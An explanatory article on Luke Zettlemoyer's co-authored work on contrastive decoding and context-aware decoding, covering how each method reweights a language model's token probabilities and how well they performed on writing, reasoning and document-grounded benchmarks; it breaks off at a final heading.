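# Luke Zettlemoyer's work on contrastive decoding and context-aware decoding

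## What problems were these methods meant to solve, and what was Zettlemoyer's part?

Contrastive decoding and context-aware decoding improve the text a language model produces without further training. They change only the last step, where a rule turns the model's predictions into words. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and Meta, co-wrote the papers that introduced both methods, which first appeared in 2022 and 2023. Contrastive decoding is for open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, where models tended to repeat themselves or drift off topic. Context-aware decoding is for tasks based on a supplied document, where models sometimes gave answers from their training instead of from the document.

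### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model processes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and a decoding rule uses them to pick the next token.

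Suppose the text so far is "She parked the" and the vocabulary has four tokens (a real one has tens of thousands). Logits of 2 for "car", 1 for "van", 0.5 for "bike" and −2 for "sorrow" become probabilities of about 0.62, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.01.

Greedy search takes the top token every time, so it picks "car". Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, and retains the ones whose tokens have the highest combined probability. If the likeliest token after "car" has probability 0.3 and the likeliest after "van" has 0.9, the pair that starts with "van" has the higher combined probability, 0.21 against 0.19. A beam of two finds that pair, but greedy search misses it because it has already chosen "car".

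Both of these search for the most probable text. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "sorrow" comes up about once in a hundred tries. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to prevent such draws. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total p, rescales those probabilities, and draws from that set. With p at 0.95, the set is "car", "van" and "bike", with rescaled probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The set shrinks to a single token where the model is nearly certain and can grow to a thousand or so where many continuations are plausible.

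### Repetition and drift

Holtzman and colleagues found that the most probable text is not the best text. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Decoding rule | Passages stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
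| Greedy search | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model; a value of 12 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among twelve equally likely tokens at every step. Human writing is far less predictable than text from greedy or beam search. These methods can also get stuck in loops, because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another. Given a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search ended up repeating the name of Mexico's national university over and over.

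Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that good text isn't the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep using less likely, more informative words. If so, a bigger model of the same kind wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method, reports figures consistent with this. When decoding maximized probability, 71% of the four-token sequences from GPT-2 XL were repeats. The rate for the much larger GPT-3 Davinci was 40%, which is better but still unusable.

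Sampling has the opposite problem, in that it sometimes draws tokens that make no sense. Each such token is unlikely, but there are many of them, and a passage takes many draws. If the chance of drawing a nonsensical token is 1% at every step, a 200-token passage will contain at least one about 87% of the time, and the model then continues from it. Nucleus sampling prevents most of these errors. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could really occur at that point.

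However, a possible token can still take the text off topic. The contrastive decoding paper includes a nucleus-sampled continuation of a prompt about a 1991 Sonic the Hedgehog game. Within a few lines the text turns into an email header, and soon after that into a first-person address to a singer. Using a larger model did very little to reduce this topic drift. On a score of how closely a continuation matches its prompt in meaning, sampled text from GPT-2 XL got 0.56 and sampled text from GPT-3 Davinci got 0.57. So the practical choice in 2022 was between search, which stayed on topic partly by repeating itself, and sampling, which produced more varied text but drifted off topic.

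### When the document and the model disagree

A different problem arises when a model answers questions about a document. The model can draw on both the context, meaning the text that comes with the question, and its prior, meaning what it would answer from training alone. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024), the context-aware decoding paper, opens with a case in which the two conflict. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, a Meta model, a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which had been true before the 2022 final. They partly attribute this to outdated training data.

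A case like this, where context and prior support different answers, is called a knowledge conflict. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes that surveys also use the term for contradictions among the supplied documents or within a model's own memory. Context-aware decoding addresses only conflicts between context and memory. That problem has persisted beyond the models of 2023. *CC-VQA* (2026) reports that the same conflict degrades answers when a system looks up articles to answer questions about images.

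A model's output is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text, and factual if it agrees with the world. These goals conflict when the text is wrong. For example, if a news article calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a summary that repeats the error is faithful to the article but not factual. Changing the capital to Canberra would make the summary factual but unfaithful.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured faithfulness and factual accuracy separately. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked every span that the article didn't support. They sorted these spans into intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information from the article, and extrinsic ones, which add information from outside it. Each of the four summarisation systems produced unsupported material in more than 70%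 of its summaries. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9% were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. In one example of the second kind, a different system correctly gave the year of a London mayoral election, which the article never mentioned. The human-written summaries did no better on faithfulness, at 23.1%, because BBC journalists had written them as introductions to the articles and added true background. Maynez and colleagues think such additions are acceptable when accurate, but report that there is no consensus on this. Over 90% of the best system's hallucinations were wrong, so making those summarisers follow the document more closely would usually have made them more accurate too.

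That doesn't hold for every test of context-aware decoding. Shi and colleagues used NQ-Swap, a question set that Shayne Longpre and colleagues made by replacing the correct name in a document with a random one. The faithful answer is the planted name, so a model scores by giving an answer that is deliberately false. With greedy search, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the planted answer only 9.6% of the time. On the ordinary version of the set, with documents intact, it scored 23.8%. The gap suggests that what the model had learned in training interfered with its use of the document, but the second score is also poor, and such interference can hardly explain that. When Shi and colleagues report gains in "factuality" on summaries, they mean consistency with the source article, which is faithfulness.

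### Pointwise mutual information

Both methods grew out of the same thought: a token's probability matters less than how much that probability changes when something else is known. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) puts a number on the change. For an output y and some piece of information c,

PMI(y; c) = log p(y | c) − log p(y)

where p(y | c) is the probability of y given c, and p(y) its probability without c. The value is zero if c makes no difference and positive if c makes y likelier.

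An invented example from conversation shows how this helps. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 1 in 100 of all replies and 2 in 100 replies to "How old are you?", while "Twenty-five" makes up 1 in 100,000 of all replies and 1 in 200 replies to that question. "I don't know" is the more probable answer, at 0.02 to 0.005. But the question only doubles the probability of "I don't know" (a PMI of 0.7, in natural logarithms), while it makes "Twenty-five" 500 times more likely (a PMI of 6.2).

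Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to dialogue in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Their baseline model, trained on film subtitles, ranked "I don't know" first when asked its age, its name or what it was doing. They changed the decoding objective to log p(T | S) − λ log p(T), where S is the message, T is the reply and λ sets the size of the penalty on replies that are likely whatever the message. At λ = 1, this is pointwise mutual information (PMI). Because p(T) is high for any fluent sentence as well as for dull ones, subtracting it also made the model favour ungrammatical replies, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words. On Twitter conversations, this raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 4.86. A second version, which generated a list of replies in the ordinary way and then reranked them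 partly by how well each predicted the message, scored 5.22.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, contrasted separate models instead. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic they trained one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, the expert, and another on toxic comments, the anti-expert. At every step they added the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits, times a strength α, to the logits of the original model. Without this steering, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts; with it, the figure was 12.8%. They also tried dropping the expert and letting the original model stand in for it, which gives

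softmax[(1 + α) × original logits − α × anti-expert logits]

This brought the figure down to 19.1% but made the output less fluent. Its perplexity, measured by a larger model, rose from about 25 to 52, compared with 32 for the full method. Context-aware decoding has the same form as this formula, but replaces the anti-expert with the model's own predictions made without the document. *DExperts* also included a safeguard later used in contrastive decoding, removing the original model's unlikely tokens before applying the contrast so that the subtraction couldn't bring them back.

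Context-aware decoding directly uses the PMI between the document and the next token. Contrastive decoding is less closely related to PMI, because it compares a large model with a small one and need not involve any missing information. Li, Holtzman and colleagues point out that if the same model is used for both sides of the comparison, but is given only a fragment of the prompt for the second, their objective becomes the 2015 dialogue objective.

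### Zettlemoyer's part

Zettlemoyer is a professor in the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering and a Senior Research Director at Meta. He is the seventh of eight authors on the contrastive decoding paper, whose first author is Xiang Lisa Li of Stanford. It appeared at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2023. He is the fifth of six authors on the context-aware decoding paper. Weijia Shi and Xiaochuang Han contributed equally to that paper and ordered their names at random. Shi and colleagues first posted it on 24 May 2023 and published it at a conference in June 2024.

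Neither paper's main text lists who did what, so Zettlemoyer's exact contribution to either isn't public. His name is near the end of both author lists, where a senior researcher who advised on the project usually appears, so he may have had that role. He and Mike Lewis of Meta are the only people on both papers. Ari Holtzman, second author of the contrastive decoding paper and first author of the study of repetition, completed his doctorate under Zettlemoyer in 2023. The two had also worked with PMI before. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), with Zettlemoyer as last author, dealt with multiple-choice questions, where "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single idea. It judged each option against its likelihood in that type of task before the model had seen the particular question. Zettlemoyer was not an author of *DExperts*, the 2015 dialogue paper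 or the repetition study.

Zettlemoyer does not seem to have spoken or written about either method on his own. His university page mentions neither, and *Luke Zettlemoyer*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, which made him a senior fellow in 2025, covers a project on a different subject. The arguments for each method therefore come from him and his co-authors together, and it would be a mistake to read them as his personal view.

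## How does contrastive decoding choose words, and how well did it work?

Contrastive decoding uses two language models, a large one (the expert) and a small one (the amateur). Small models produce repetitive or off-topic text more often than large ones. If the amateur gives a token as much probability as the expert does, the token may well reflect one of these faults. The method therefore favours the tokens whose probability under the expert most exceeds their probability under the amateur.

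### The rule

At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Find the expert's most probable token and discard every token with less than a fraction β of its probability. Li and colleagues set this plausibility threshold to 0.1.
2. Score each remaining token by log p(expert) − log p(amateur).
3. Add the scores up along each partial text and use beam search, with a beam of five, to look for the continuation with the highest total.

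Here is an invented example with three candidate tokens:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.001 | 3.69, but discarded |

The expert's top probability is 0.50, so the cutoff is 0.05, which excludes C because the expert gives it only 0.04. Greedy search would choose A. Contrastive decoding ranks B first because the expert gives B five times the amateur's probability but gives A a slightly lower probability than the amateur does. Without the cutoff, C would rank first despite its low probability under the expert.

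Li and colleagues checked whether the score also ranks whole passages sensibly. On Wikipedia text, the expert's average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive output, −2.93 for nucleus-sampled output and −3.20 for the human original, so choosing the most probable text would select the repetitive output. The contrastive scores were 0.21, 0.59 and 0.62, which put the human text first, far above the repetitive output but only just above the sampled text.

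### Why the threshold is needed

The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. In one of the paper's examples, where "1961" was a good next token, the expert gave the absurd token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the amateur gave it 8 in 100 trillion. "NetMessage" therefore scored 10.6, the highest of any token, but the threshold removes it.

The contrast can also score an obvious token too low. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its score is therefore almost zero (0.0006), and plenty of bad continuations score higher. The threshold rules these out too, because all the other tokens together have a probability of only about 0.01, well below the cutoff of 0.099. With β at 0.1, the contrast has no effect whenever the expert gives one token a probability above about 0.91, since no other token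 can reach a tenth of that.

### Choosing the amateur

The amateur should share the expert's faults but few of its strengths. Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the expert's family: GPT-2 small (about 100 million parameters) for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), and OPT-125M for Meta's OPT-13B. To compare probabilities, the method needs both models to split text into the same tokens, which models in a family usually do. GPT-J, from a different developer, also worked as an expert with GPT-2 small because the two share a vocabulary.

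They also set the amateur's temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, to 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1.0 for OPT. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the tokens the amateur already rates most likely, which increases the penalty on them. They gave the amateur only the last token of the prompt, so that tokens related to the prompt would score higher.

### Tests on open-ended writing

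The tests used news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories. Each model received the first 32 words of a passage and continued it for 256 tokens. These are the results for OPT-13B on Wikipedia text:

| Decoding rule | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

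Diversity falls when a text repeats phrases of two to four tokens. MAUVE measures how similar a set of generated texts is to a set of human-written ones. Coherence measures how closely a continuation matches its prompt in meaning. Greedy search scores well on coherence partly because it repeats itself. Contrastive decoding had the highest coherence, without that repetition.

Li and colleagues also asked judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of continuations. On average, the judges rated contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, and more fluent 1.4 times as often. But for stories by GPT-2 XL, the judges found nucleus sampling more fluent in 49% of pairs and contrastive decoding more fluent in 40%.

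Li and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the method at a time to measure its contribution. When they removed the threshold, MAUVE for GPT-2 XL fell from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE was 0.73 when the amateur was a trigram model, which predicts each token from the previous two, presumably because such a crude model makes mistakes the expert would never make. Hiding the prompt from the amateur made little difference to human judges, who preferred that version for coherence by 42% to 40%. Some of the advantage came from the search, since sampling from the contrastive scores instead kept coherence at 0.68 but cut MAUVE to 0.85, slightly below nucleus sampling's 0.87.

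None of these tests measured whether the text was true, and a judge rating coherence has no reason to penalize a factual error that stays on topic. In continuing the prompt about the 1991 game Sonic the Hedgehog, contrastive decoding stayed on the game throughout, while nucleus sampling drifted into an email. But contrastive decoding called the game an expansion pack for Sonic CD, which came out in 1993, and a spiritual successor to Sonic 3 & Knuckles, which came out in 1994.

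The method also failed at summarization, where using a small summarization model as the amateur gave worse scores than plain beam search. Li and colleagues argue that in such tasks the most probable output of both models is already good, so there is little bad behaviour to subtract.

### Contrastive search

Soon after contrastive decoding was published, a rival method called contrastive search did better with human readers. Contrastive search uses a single model. It takes the model's top few tokens and lowers each one's score according to how closely its internal representation resembles that of any earlier token, which directly discourages repetition. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, using the prompts and published outputs from the original contrastive decoding paper. Four graders judged which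 of two texts a human was more likely to have written. They chose contrastive search 68.5% of the time on news, 65% on Wikipedia and 67% on stories.

Contrastive decoding still won on MAUVE, by 0.91 to 0.78 on Wikipedia text. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE doesn't track human preference, which weakens one of the main automatic results for contrastive decoding. Su is also the lead author of contrastive search, so this wasn't a neutral test. Greedy search scored best on their own coherence measure, which is based on the probability another model assigns to the text. The human comparison is stronger evidence, although it covers only 150 prompts and one old model.

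### Reasoning and recall

Mike Lewis, one of the original authors, later tried the method on problems with right answers. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the threshold but changed the score to

(1 + α) × expert logit − α × amateur logit

where α is the strength of the contrast. At 0 this is ordinary decoding, and as α grows the ranking approaches that of the original rule. At their usual setting of 0.5 it is much gentler. In the invented example above it would pick A, and B would overtake only at a strength of about 0.9.

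Their main expert was LLaMA-65B, with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at a strength of 0.5.

| Task | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no questions) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
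| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72.2 | 69.9 |

O'Brien and Lewis found a gain on GSM8K at every model size they tried, but only when the model wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that contrastive decoding amplifies whatever the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it can't help with problems far beyond the expert's ability, such as most of MATH. It also didn't improve calculation. In a hand check of 100 GSM8K answers, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while misunderstandings fell from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20. These differences are too small to establish much, but contrastive decoding also showed no gain in a separate test of arithmetic alone.

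They also found that a capable amateur makes performance worse. With a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur, the GSM8K score was 49.9, lower than with ordinary decoding. Using a copy of the same model from a tenth of the way through its training raised the score to 57.0, so the amateur apparently has to be weak but not necessarily small.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offered a theory of why the method works and when it should fail. It is easiest to see by rearranging O'Brien and Lewis's score:

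expert logit + α × (expert logit − amateur logit)

This starts at the expert and continues in the direction that leads from the amateur to the expert. Suppose that a token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. Then the score equals the logit of a hypothetical larger model, whose size is

expert size × (expert size ÷ amateur size)^α

If a model's scores change linearly with the logarithm of its size, contrastive decoding with LLaMA-65B, a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur and a strength of 0.5 approximates the scores of a model with about 430 billion parameters. A smaller amateur raises that number, which fits the finding that the method works best when the two models differ greatly in size.

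The proof requires an amateur temperature above 1, which means subtracting the amateur at less than full weight. The original experiments used temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, so the theorem doesn't cover them. At exactly 1, the score is only the slope of the line, and no model of finite size corresponds to it.

The straight-line extrapolation is also the method's weak point. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question whose clues point to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, so its logit barely rises with size. The expert also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", while the amateur gives it almost none. Extending both lines ranks "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates can't fly and so don't fit the clues. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". The threshold removes some of these cases, but not those where the expert gives the unusual answer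 a fair probability. Obvious blindness could help explain the losses on factual recall, where the obvious answer is often right.

Chang and colleagues also tested factual accuracy, which the original paper did not. They measured the share of names in generated text that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages. Contrastive decoding lowered that share from 43.3% to 40.9% with Pythia 6.9B but raised it from 34.3% to 36.0% with OPT-6.7B, while making the text more varied in both cases. To improve these results, they retrained the amateur so that the combined prediction follows a curve that levels off as models grow. This reduced the shares to 40.0% for Pythia and 32.3% for OPT, but it required the extra training that contrastive decoding was meant to avoid.

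### Newer models

The gains look smaller on models trained to follow instructions. Chufan Shi and colleagues (2024) compared 14 decoding rules on Meta's Llama 2 in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*. On GSM8K, contrastive decoding raised the 70-billion-parameter base model from 57.4% to 63.9%, but the chat version only from 51.9% to 52.2%, probably because chat training concentrates probability on fewer tokens and leaves any decoding rule less to choose from. For open-ended writing with the 7-billion-parameter base model, nucleus sampling beat contrastive decoding on MAUVE in all three domains, with scores of 0.95 and 0.85 on news. Contrastive decoding was also about 1.4 times slower than greedy search and sensitive to its settings.

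Work on models that describe images raises a different doubt. Contrastive methods there usually compare a model with a weakened version of itself, and often use the plausibility threshold too. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports that when models sampled their answers, the threshold alone improved scores by about 2.5%, as much as various contrastive methods did. Cutting off unlikely tokens brings sampling closer to greedy search, and *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that greedy search beat every contrastive method tested at avoiding mentions of objects that weren't in the picture.

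The threshold alone can't explain O'Brien and Lewis's results, because they compared greedy decoding with and without the contrast, and the threshold never removes the top token. It might explain part of the original advantage over nucleus sampling, which allows many tokens that the threshold would discard.

A suitable amateur can also be hard to find. *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (2024) notes that there is often no readily available smaller model with the same vocabulary. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025), which uses several amateurs at once, still ran its tests on GPT-2 and OPT. If the expert is a fine-tuned model, the model it was tuned from can serve as the amateur. In *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B scored 33.1% on GSM8K with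 the untuned 7B model as the amateur and 28.4% with a 1.1-billion-parameter amateur. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) pairs models the same way to write training data for other models.

For more recent model pairs, the evidence is mostly about speed. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and Qwen3 8B with Qwen3 1.7B. Across these pairs and a third, the tuned and untuned versions of one model, the probabilities that the expert and amateur gave the chosen token differed by a factor of less than 2.7 at 81% of positions. With the Llama 3 pair, the expert alone ran about 1.3 times as fast as contrastive decoding. Liu and colleagues recovered the lost time by having a helper that needs little compute propose several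 tokens for both models to check at once. This made contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times faster on average without changing its output. They set out to measure speed, so their results don't show how much the contrast improves the answers of models like these.

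## How does context-aware decoding make a model follow the text it is given?

At each step, context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the same model with and without the supplied document, then favours the tokens that the document made more likely. Because the model is the same, any difference between the two sets of predictions comes from the document. CAD is close to contrastive decoding, with the expert model run without the document serving as the amateur.

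### The rule

Each candidate token has a probability with the context, p(with), and a probability without it, p(without). Both runs include the question and the answer so far. Shi and colleagues give each token the weight

p(with) × [p(with) ÷ p(without)]^α

The ratio in brackets is above 1 if the document makes the token more likely and below 1 if less likely. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the document and the token. The contrast strength α sets how much the ratio counts, and when α is 0 the rule is ordinary decoding. The weights don't add up to one, so the last step divides each by their total.

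In practice it is easier to work with logits. The logarithm of the weight is

(1 + α) × log p(with) − α × log p(without)

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that step. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the output of the softmax, so logits can replace the log-probabilities:

softmax[(1 + α) × logits with context − α × logits without context]

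Shi and colleagues point out that some image generators use the same formula, under the name classifier-free guidance, to make a picture match its description more closely.

Their World Cup example shows the effect. The document lists three Argentine wins, but the model still answers "Two". Suppose that these are the probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | With document | Without document | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
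|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Greedy decoding with the document picks "Two". With α = 1, the weight of "Two" is 0.60 × (0.60 ÷ 0.90) = 0.40, and the weight of "Three" is 0.40 × (0.40 ÷ 0.10) = 1.60. Dividing by the total of 2.00 gives probabilities of 0.20 for "Two" and 0.80 for "Three". "Three" becomes the more likely answer once α exceeds about 0.23.

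In this example, the document had already made the model more likely to choose "Three", though not by enough, and CAD increases that shift. CAD can only strengthen an effect the document already has on the model's probabilities. If the document had left them unchanged, both ratios would be 1 and CAD would change nothing.

### Differences from contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding ranks the tokens that pass its threshold by the ratio alone. CAD also multiplies by the token's probability with the document, which gives some protection against absurd tokens. For example, only the threshold removed "NetMessage" in contrastive decoding, but with the same probabilities and a strength of 1, CAD would give the token a weight of only about 0.0001.

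However, the published CAD formula has no plausibility threshold, and this protection can fail. Suppose a stray token in the World Cup example has a probability of 1 in 10,000 with the document and 1 in 100 million without it. At a strength of 1, its weight is 1, so it gets a third of the total probability, more than "Two". At a strength of 0.5, its share is below 1%.

### Tests on summaries

Shi and colleagues tested eight models released between 2021 and 2023: two sizes each of OPT, LLaMA, GPT-Neo (from the research group EleutherAI) and FLAN-T5 (from Google). Only FLAN-T5 had been trained to follow instructions.

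Zettlemoyer and his coauthors tested summarization on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN-DM) and from the BBC (XSUM). The context was the article, and the question was an instruction such as "Summarize the article in one sentence". The run without context received only the instruction, so its predictions reflected what news summaries tend to contain. They set α to 0.5 for CAD, and used nucleus sampling with p at 0.9 for both CAD and the ordinary decoding they compared it with.

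These are the results for LLaMA-30B:

| Measure | Ordinary | CAD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-DM, FactKB | 76.8 | 87.8 |
| CNN-DM, ROUGE-L | 25.8 | 31.8 |
| XSUM, FactKB | 47.7 | 66.4 |
| XSUM, ROUGE-L | 18.7 | 22.0 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of its wording a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. FactKB is a classifier that reads a summary together with its article and labels the summary factual or not, so it measures faithfulness. Both scores rose for all eight models on both sets of articles. The gain in FactKB on CNN-DM was smallest for FLAN-T5 11B, which already scored 90.4 and rose to 93.1. (The paper's text puts LLaMA-30B's gain in ROUGE-L on CNN-DM at 21%, but its own table implies 23%.)

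One of the BBC articles was an obituary of an Irish actor named Lally, who had died in hospital on a Tuesday. Ordinary decoding produced the summary "Westminister actor Pat Lally died in hospital on Tuesday night aged 82". CAD produced "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel, has died in hospital on Tuesday", which the article supports.

The summary results are weaker evidence than they look because they rest entirely on automatic scores. In *FactKB*, Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) compared their classifier with human judgments of summaries. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.45 to 0.57 on CNN-DM and 0.29 to 0.39 on XSUM. That was better than most rival measures but still moderate, and it was lowest on XSUM, where CAD's gains were often largest. Yulia Tsvetkov co-wrote both the FactKB and CAD papers.

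The comparison with sampling may also overstate CAD's benefit. When the run without the article gives the candidate tokens similar logits, subtracting them changes little, and the formula mainly multiplies the logits from the run with the article by 1 + α. This concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. With α = 0.5, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would become 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Some of the improvement could therefore come from drawing fewer unlikely tokens, which a lower sampling temperature would also achieve. Shi and colleagues don't report a comparison with lower-temperature sampling.

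### Tests on knowledge conflicts

This objection doesn't apply to the tests on knowledge conflicts, where Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout and set α to 1. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which token has the highest logit, so any gain in these tests has to come from the subtraction.

NQ-Swap comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues' *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They swapped answers that were people, places, organisations, dates or numbers. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the altered passage says the country declared war on Taiwan.

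The altered passages are imperfect, so even a careful reader would fall well short of 100% on a set like this. Longpre and colleagues checked 80 to 100 examples of each kind of replacement by hand. For random replacements of the same type, the answer they picked from the passage matched the planted one 82% of the time. For unaltered passages, their answer matched the original one 91% of the time.

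MemoTrap tests whether a model can depart from a familiar saying. One prompt asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", where the usual ending is "fonder". Alisa Liu, the first author of *DExperts*, created the 936 examples with Jiacheng Liu for a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Shi and colleagues treated the instruction as the context and the start of the proverb as the question. Without the instruction, the model completes the proverb, so CAD lowers the score of the usual ending. MemoTrap therefore tests whether a model follows instructions more than whether it reads a document.

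The table gives exact match (the percentage of answers identical to the reference) for the larger model in each family, first with ordinary decoding and then with CAD.

| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Unaltered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 → 36.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
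| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

LLaMA-30B gave the planted answer almost four times as often with CAD, a large effect for a change in decoding alone, but it still failed on more than 60% of the questions. FLAN-T5 11B without CAD scored nearly twice as high as LLaMA-30B with it, so training seems to have done much more than decoding to make a model use the passage. The comparison is imperfect because FLAN-T5's training included the ordinary version of these questions. Shi and colleagues attribute FLAN-T5's drop on unaltered questions under CAD to that training.

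The other models also improved on unaltered questions, where the passage contains the true answer and often agrees with what the model learned in training. So CAD did more than override outdated or contradictory knowledge. These models had not been trained to answer questions from a passage, and the contrast probably helped by making words from the passage more likely.

### Does a larger model need it more?

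Shi and colleagues also ran CAD on seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On CNN-DM the gain stayed about the same at every size, but on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap it grew with model size. The researchers suggest that larger models benefit more from CAD because they rely more on what they learned in training and less on the context.

In the paper's table, the gain from context-aware decoding doesn't grow steadily with model size. From OPT-13B to OPT-30B, it fell from 18.1 points to 14.3 on NQ-Swap and rose only from 12.0 to 12.6 on MemoTrap. The overall growth must therefore come mainly from increases among the smaller models.

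Other studies support the idea that larger models rely more on memory. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters to answer questions from passages. Of the responses that gave either the original answer or the planted one, the share giving the original rose with model size. McKenzie and colleagues found that most families of models did worse on MemoTrap as model size increased, and that GPT-4 scored below chance when choosing between the two endings. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that, among newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved on MemoTrap when they reasoned for longer, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

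Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran the most recent check, in *Memory vs. Context?*, on 31 models, including Qwen3 from Alibaba and Ministral-3 from Mistral. They gave each model a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, and then asked about the same fact. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. This is partly because small models have memorized less. Even without a false statement, none of the Pythia models (another EleutherAI family) up to 2.8 billion parameters could name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorized answer to give instead of the one in the prompt.

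Factors other than size also had large effects. Training after the initial stage made Qwen3 models give the memorized answer 12.7 percentage points less often on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 give it 20.9 points more often. For Qwen3-14B, rewording the question alone changed the rate by up to 95 points. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't test CAD, but their results suggest that its benefit on a current model is hard to predict from size alone.

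### An independent test

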